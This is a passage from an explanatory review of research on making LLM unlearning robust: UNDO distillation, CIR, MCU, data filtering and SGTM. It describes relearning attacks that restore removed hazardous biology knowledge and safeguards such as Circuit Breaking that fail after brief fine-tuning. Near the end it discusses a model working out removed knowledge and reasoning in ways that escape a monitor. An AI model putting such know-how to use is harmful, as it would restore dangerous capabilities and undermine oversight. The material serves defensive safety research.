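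Roger did concede that a developer could run UNDO with about 10% of the compute of a full distillation, to check that the plan works before doing the full run. He said this made the method much more relevant than he had thought. It is a sensible use, because a trial run only has to reveal problems with the teacher or the training setup, not produce a robust model. The Gemma results suggest interpreting such a trial with some care, since a student can fail to recover because it trained too little.

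Roger also proposed using more selective noise to save compute. UNDO damages the whole network, including the parts that support wanted abilities, and most of the distillation goes into repairing those parts. He guessed that selective noise could bring nearly perfect robustness with about 1% of the original training compute. The authors agreed that the idea was promising, and one of them thought its success would depend on how broad the capability is and how widely it spreads through the weights. Single facts are good targets because they are often stored in specific parts of a network. Deception would be much harder to target because it relies on many abilities at once, such as keeping track of what is true and what someone else believes.

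Hazardous biology probably lies between the two, since it includes specific facts but overlaps with ordinary biology. Bruce Lee's view that the same weights support many behaviors is a reason to doubt Roger's 1% figure, which remains a guess because the team did not test targeted noise.

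## What this means for open-weight models

A company that keeps a model's weights private can check what users ask, screen the answers and refuse to train the model on dangerous text. It gives up these controls when it publishes the weights, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Ignorance* that anyone can then change the model as they like.

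Suppression is a poor safeguard under these conditions. Attackers have undone earlier protections within a few hundred training steps, and users can undo them by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested Circuit Breaking, which scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful text. This protection quickly stopped working when they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The developer of an open-weight model has to remove a dangerous capability before release or keep the model from learning it.

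### Lee's case against cheap removal

Bruce Lee's doubts about using little compute to remove knowledge from a model are based on his view of how networks learn, which he set out in late 2025 in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*.

In Kamath's account, a network keeps whatever weights help it predict text. Training doesn't require it to store Korean or virology separately, so the same weights come to support many behaviors. Removing one capability means rebuilding structure that the others also use, which gets harder as more of that structure has to change. Most unlearning methods barely change the weights. They break the link between a question and its answer but leave the structure behind it intact, so restoring the link is the easiest change for further training to make.

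Lee concludes that the search for a robust algorithm that needs little compute may be misguided and that "the goal itself may be incoherent". He makes an exception for networks that are sparse and fully interpretable, which nobody has yet built at the scale of the leading models. He accepts that suppression may be enough where the risk is less severe. Where suppression isn't enough, he thinks the developer has to damage the network heavily, by an amount that probably depends on the model's size, its training time and the capability. The developer then has to repair the model and attack it to find out whether the capability is gone.

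Lee says he has no formal argument that further training must take the easy route. His main evidence is the oracle-matching experiment, which can't rule out a method that separates harmful from harmless knowledge inside the network.

### Methods that claim robustness without retraining

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* starts from a similar premise but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its experiment, the weight changes that made a small Llama model unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" also worked against "The capital of Spain is Madrid", 84% as strongly. Most of the unlearning had affected general mechanisms the model uses for both facts. An attacker can restore those mechanisms by training the model on text about other facts, which brings back the forgotten fact.

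CIR tries to leave the general machinery alone:

1. The developer runs the unwanted text through the model. At each MLP layer, the type of layer thought to store facts, the developer records the incoming activations and the gradients (the error signals that training sends back).
2. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these numbers vary most across the text. Directions that many passages share are probably general.
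3. The developer subtracts the average and the strongest shared directions from each activation, and does the same for the gradients. For an activation a and shared directions vᵢ of length 1, what remains is a − Σᵢ (a · vᵢ) vᵢ.
4. The weight changes are computed only from what remains.

The main test used Llama-3.1-8B and the facts behind 112 biology and 165 cyber questions from WMDP. Unlearning stopped once the model's loss on general text rose by 0.1%. The limit was 3% for the rival methods because they achieved almost nothing at 0.1%. The attack was Deeb and Roger's test with held-back facts.

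On biology, CIR reduced accuracy after the attack 80 times as much as the best rival, Circuit Breaking. The ratio is so large mainly because Circuit Breaking failed. Accuracy could fall only about 40 points before reaching the level of guessing, so Circuit Breaking can't have lowered it by much more than half a point.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a mathematical account of the same weakness. They estimate how much of the change along direction k an attack reverses after T training steps:

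recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c σₖ² T)

Here σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, and c is a constant. If c σₖ² T is 3, the attack reverses 95% of the change. Along a direction with a hundredth of that variance, it reverses only 3%. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the highest-variance directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, which shifts the changes toward directions where they are harder to reverse.

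They tested MCU on Llama-3.1-8B with the same kind of attack, alone and in combination with CIR:

| Method | Biology: before → after attack | Cyber: before → after attack | General knowledge (MMLU), biology / cyber model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | 57.6% | 65.1% |
| RMU | 26.7% → 49.8% | 28.7% → 54.6% | 45.5% / 52.8% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.0% → 48.7% | 28.8% → 53.9% | 46.5% / 49.3% |
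| CIR | 22.1% → 29.7% | 20.2% → 37.2% | 64.8% / 65.0% |
| CIR with MCU | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 31.6% | 64.5% / 64.7% |

MCU barely helped RMU. Combined with CIR, it kept biology accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing, even after the attack, and lowered the general knowledge score by less than one point. This is good evidence against the broadest version of Lee's claim, since the method takes little compute and the attack did not bring the facts back.

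But the evidence covers only a few hundred separate facts, whereas Lee's experiments removed a whole language and half of arithmetic. Both sides may be right if single facts can be separated from the rest of a network but broad skills can't. Compute wouldn't prevent CIR from covering more facts, since each takes less than three seconds of GPU time and 10,000 would take about eight hours. But the biology test used its 0.1% damage allowance on 112 facts, and nobody knows whether removing 10,000 would stay within it. The CIR paper also warns that good training data for so many hazardous facts don't exist and would be dangerous to publish.

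The attack was also limited because it retrained the model only on related facts. An attacker with a textbook could teach the model the missing facts directly, and the test doesn't measure how long that would take.

Two other methods appeared in 2026. In *Not All Change Is Damage*, Li, Tao and colleagues simulate relearning attacks during unlearning. In models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, this lowered later recovery of the unlearned knowledge by about 30 points on average and left the models better at learning new tasks. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues move hazardous knowledge into extra subnetworks that the developer removes before release. Ordinary fine-tuning raised one model's WMDP biology score only from 32.4% to 42.8%, but the extra subnetworks were still attached during fine-tuning, so this did not test an attack on the released weights.

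None of the main experiments on these four methods included UNDO or a model trained on filtered data, so it is unclear whether any of the methods protects better than UNDO or comes close to true removal.

### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

Data filtering avoids the problem of shared weights, because the model never builds the unwanted capability. O'Brien and colleagues tested it on models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to hazardous biology. One version removed every flagged document, more than 8% of the total. In another, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and put harmless ones back. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute and did not measurably harm unrelated abilities.

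The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training withstood. O'Brien and colleagues call the work of Lee and colleagues closely related, but note that its attacks stopped at 500 steps. Their own attack took only about 17 hours on two H200 chips, so a determined attacker could run a much longer one.

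They also found a flaw in WMDP that affects many unlearning results. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models performed at chance on that version before any attack.

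Filtering whole documents wastes useful text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge and keep biology, as a stand-in for separating dangerous from ordinary science. The stronger version of their method replaces each medical token with a blank marker, and the model never learns to predict what was there.

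The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to reducing the compute by a factor of about 30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams and lost little on other subjects.

The 7,000-fold figure describes the model before an attack. Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text an attacker needs to make a model match an unfiltered one. Token filtering required 13 times as much text as RMU, and document filtering only 1.5 times as much. The advantage over RMU grew with model size, but larger models of every kind needed less retraining relative to their original training.

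Rathi and Radford cite Lee and colleagues, and apparently Lee's essay as well, for the view that a capability is very hard to remove once a model has it. They list distillation from an unlearned model as a possible alternative to filtering.

Shilov and colleagues address a different weakness of filtering, which is that some harmful text always slips through. Two of them, Alex Cloud and Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, also worked on "Distillation Robustifies Unlearning". Their method, Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), is a form of gradient routing, which controls which weights learn from which text. They reserve a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject and train as follows:

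- Text labeled as unwanted changes only the reserved weights.
- On some of the text labeled as harmless, the reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- All other text, including any unwanted text that the labels missed, trains the whole network.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Unwanted text that the labels missed still mostly changes the reserved weights, so it does little harm. In a test with English and Spanish stories, the labels missed 144 million tokens of Spanish. The rest of the network learned only as much from them as an ordinary model would from about one million tokens.

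Shilov and colleagues then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed biology. They measured how much biology text it took to bring each version back to the level of an unfiltered model:

| Method | Biology text needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million tokens |
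| SGTM | 92 million tokens |

SGTM matched the stricter filter while still learning from the neighboring subjects, but it used about 5% more compute. Some of its resistance may come from slightly weaker general performance, and the model is far too small to test directly for dangerous capabilities.

In all three studies, filtering resisted relearning better than suppression did, but by different amounts. For filtering whole documents, the advantage ranged from 1.5 times to more than 10 times. The studies differed in subject, model size and measure of recovery, so no single figure is likely to hold for a new model.

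Filtering and SGTM both require the developer to choose what to leave out before training. Unlearn-and-Distill is useful to developers who already have a model with the unwanted capability, especially if they plan to keep that model private and publish a distilled copy. No AI company appears to have reported using it this way.

Filtering is already common among leading developers, although O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked. Filtering may also be less effective against hacking than against hazardous biology, because hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which a developer can't leave out of a model meant to write software.

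### Working out what was removed

A capable model might work out missing knowledge from what it still knows, or a user might supply it. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use supplied knowledge by asking them 1,000 biology questions, each with a passage containing the answer. The models answered well. Adding Circuit Breaking made them much worse at using the passage, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without a model. That is less reassuring if the model can combine many passages into a plan the user could not have made alone.

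A reader of the team's online summary asked about the first possibility. One of Lee's co-authors replied that unlearning might not stop a very capable model from working everything out again, but would probably make it reason at greater length and more explicitly, which a monitor could catch. Rathi and Radford make a similar argument for filtering. The reader objected that stopping such reasoning whenever it appears would eventually favor reasoning that escapes notice. The co-author doubted this would happen unless developers also used the monitor's output to train the model.

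The reply is reasonable for a model that runs on a company's own servers, as long as the model writes its reasoning in plain language, a condition Lee states in his essay. It is much weaker for open-weight models, because the person running the model may be the one who wants the dangerous answer, and no one else sees the reasoning. Removal can still slow that person down, since the model has to derive the missing knowledge or be given it, and may get parts of it wrong. None of these studies measured that delay for a model that reasons well.
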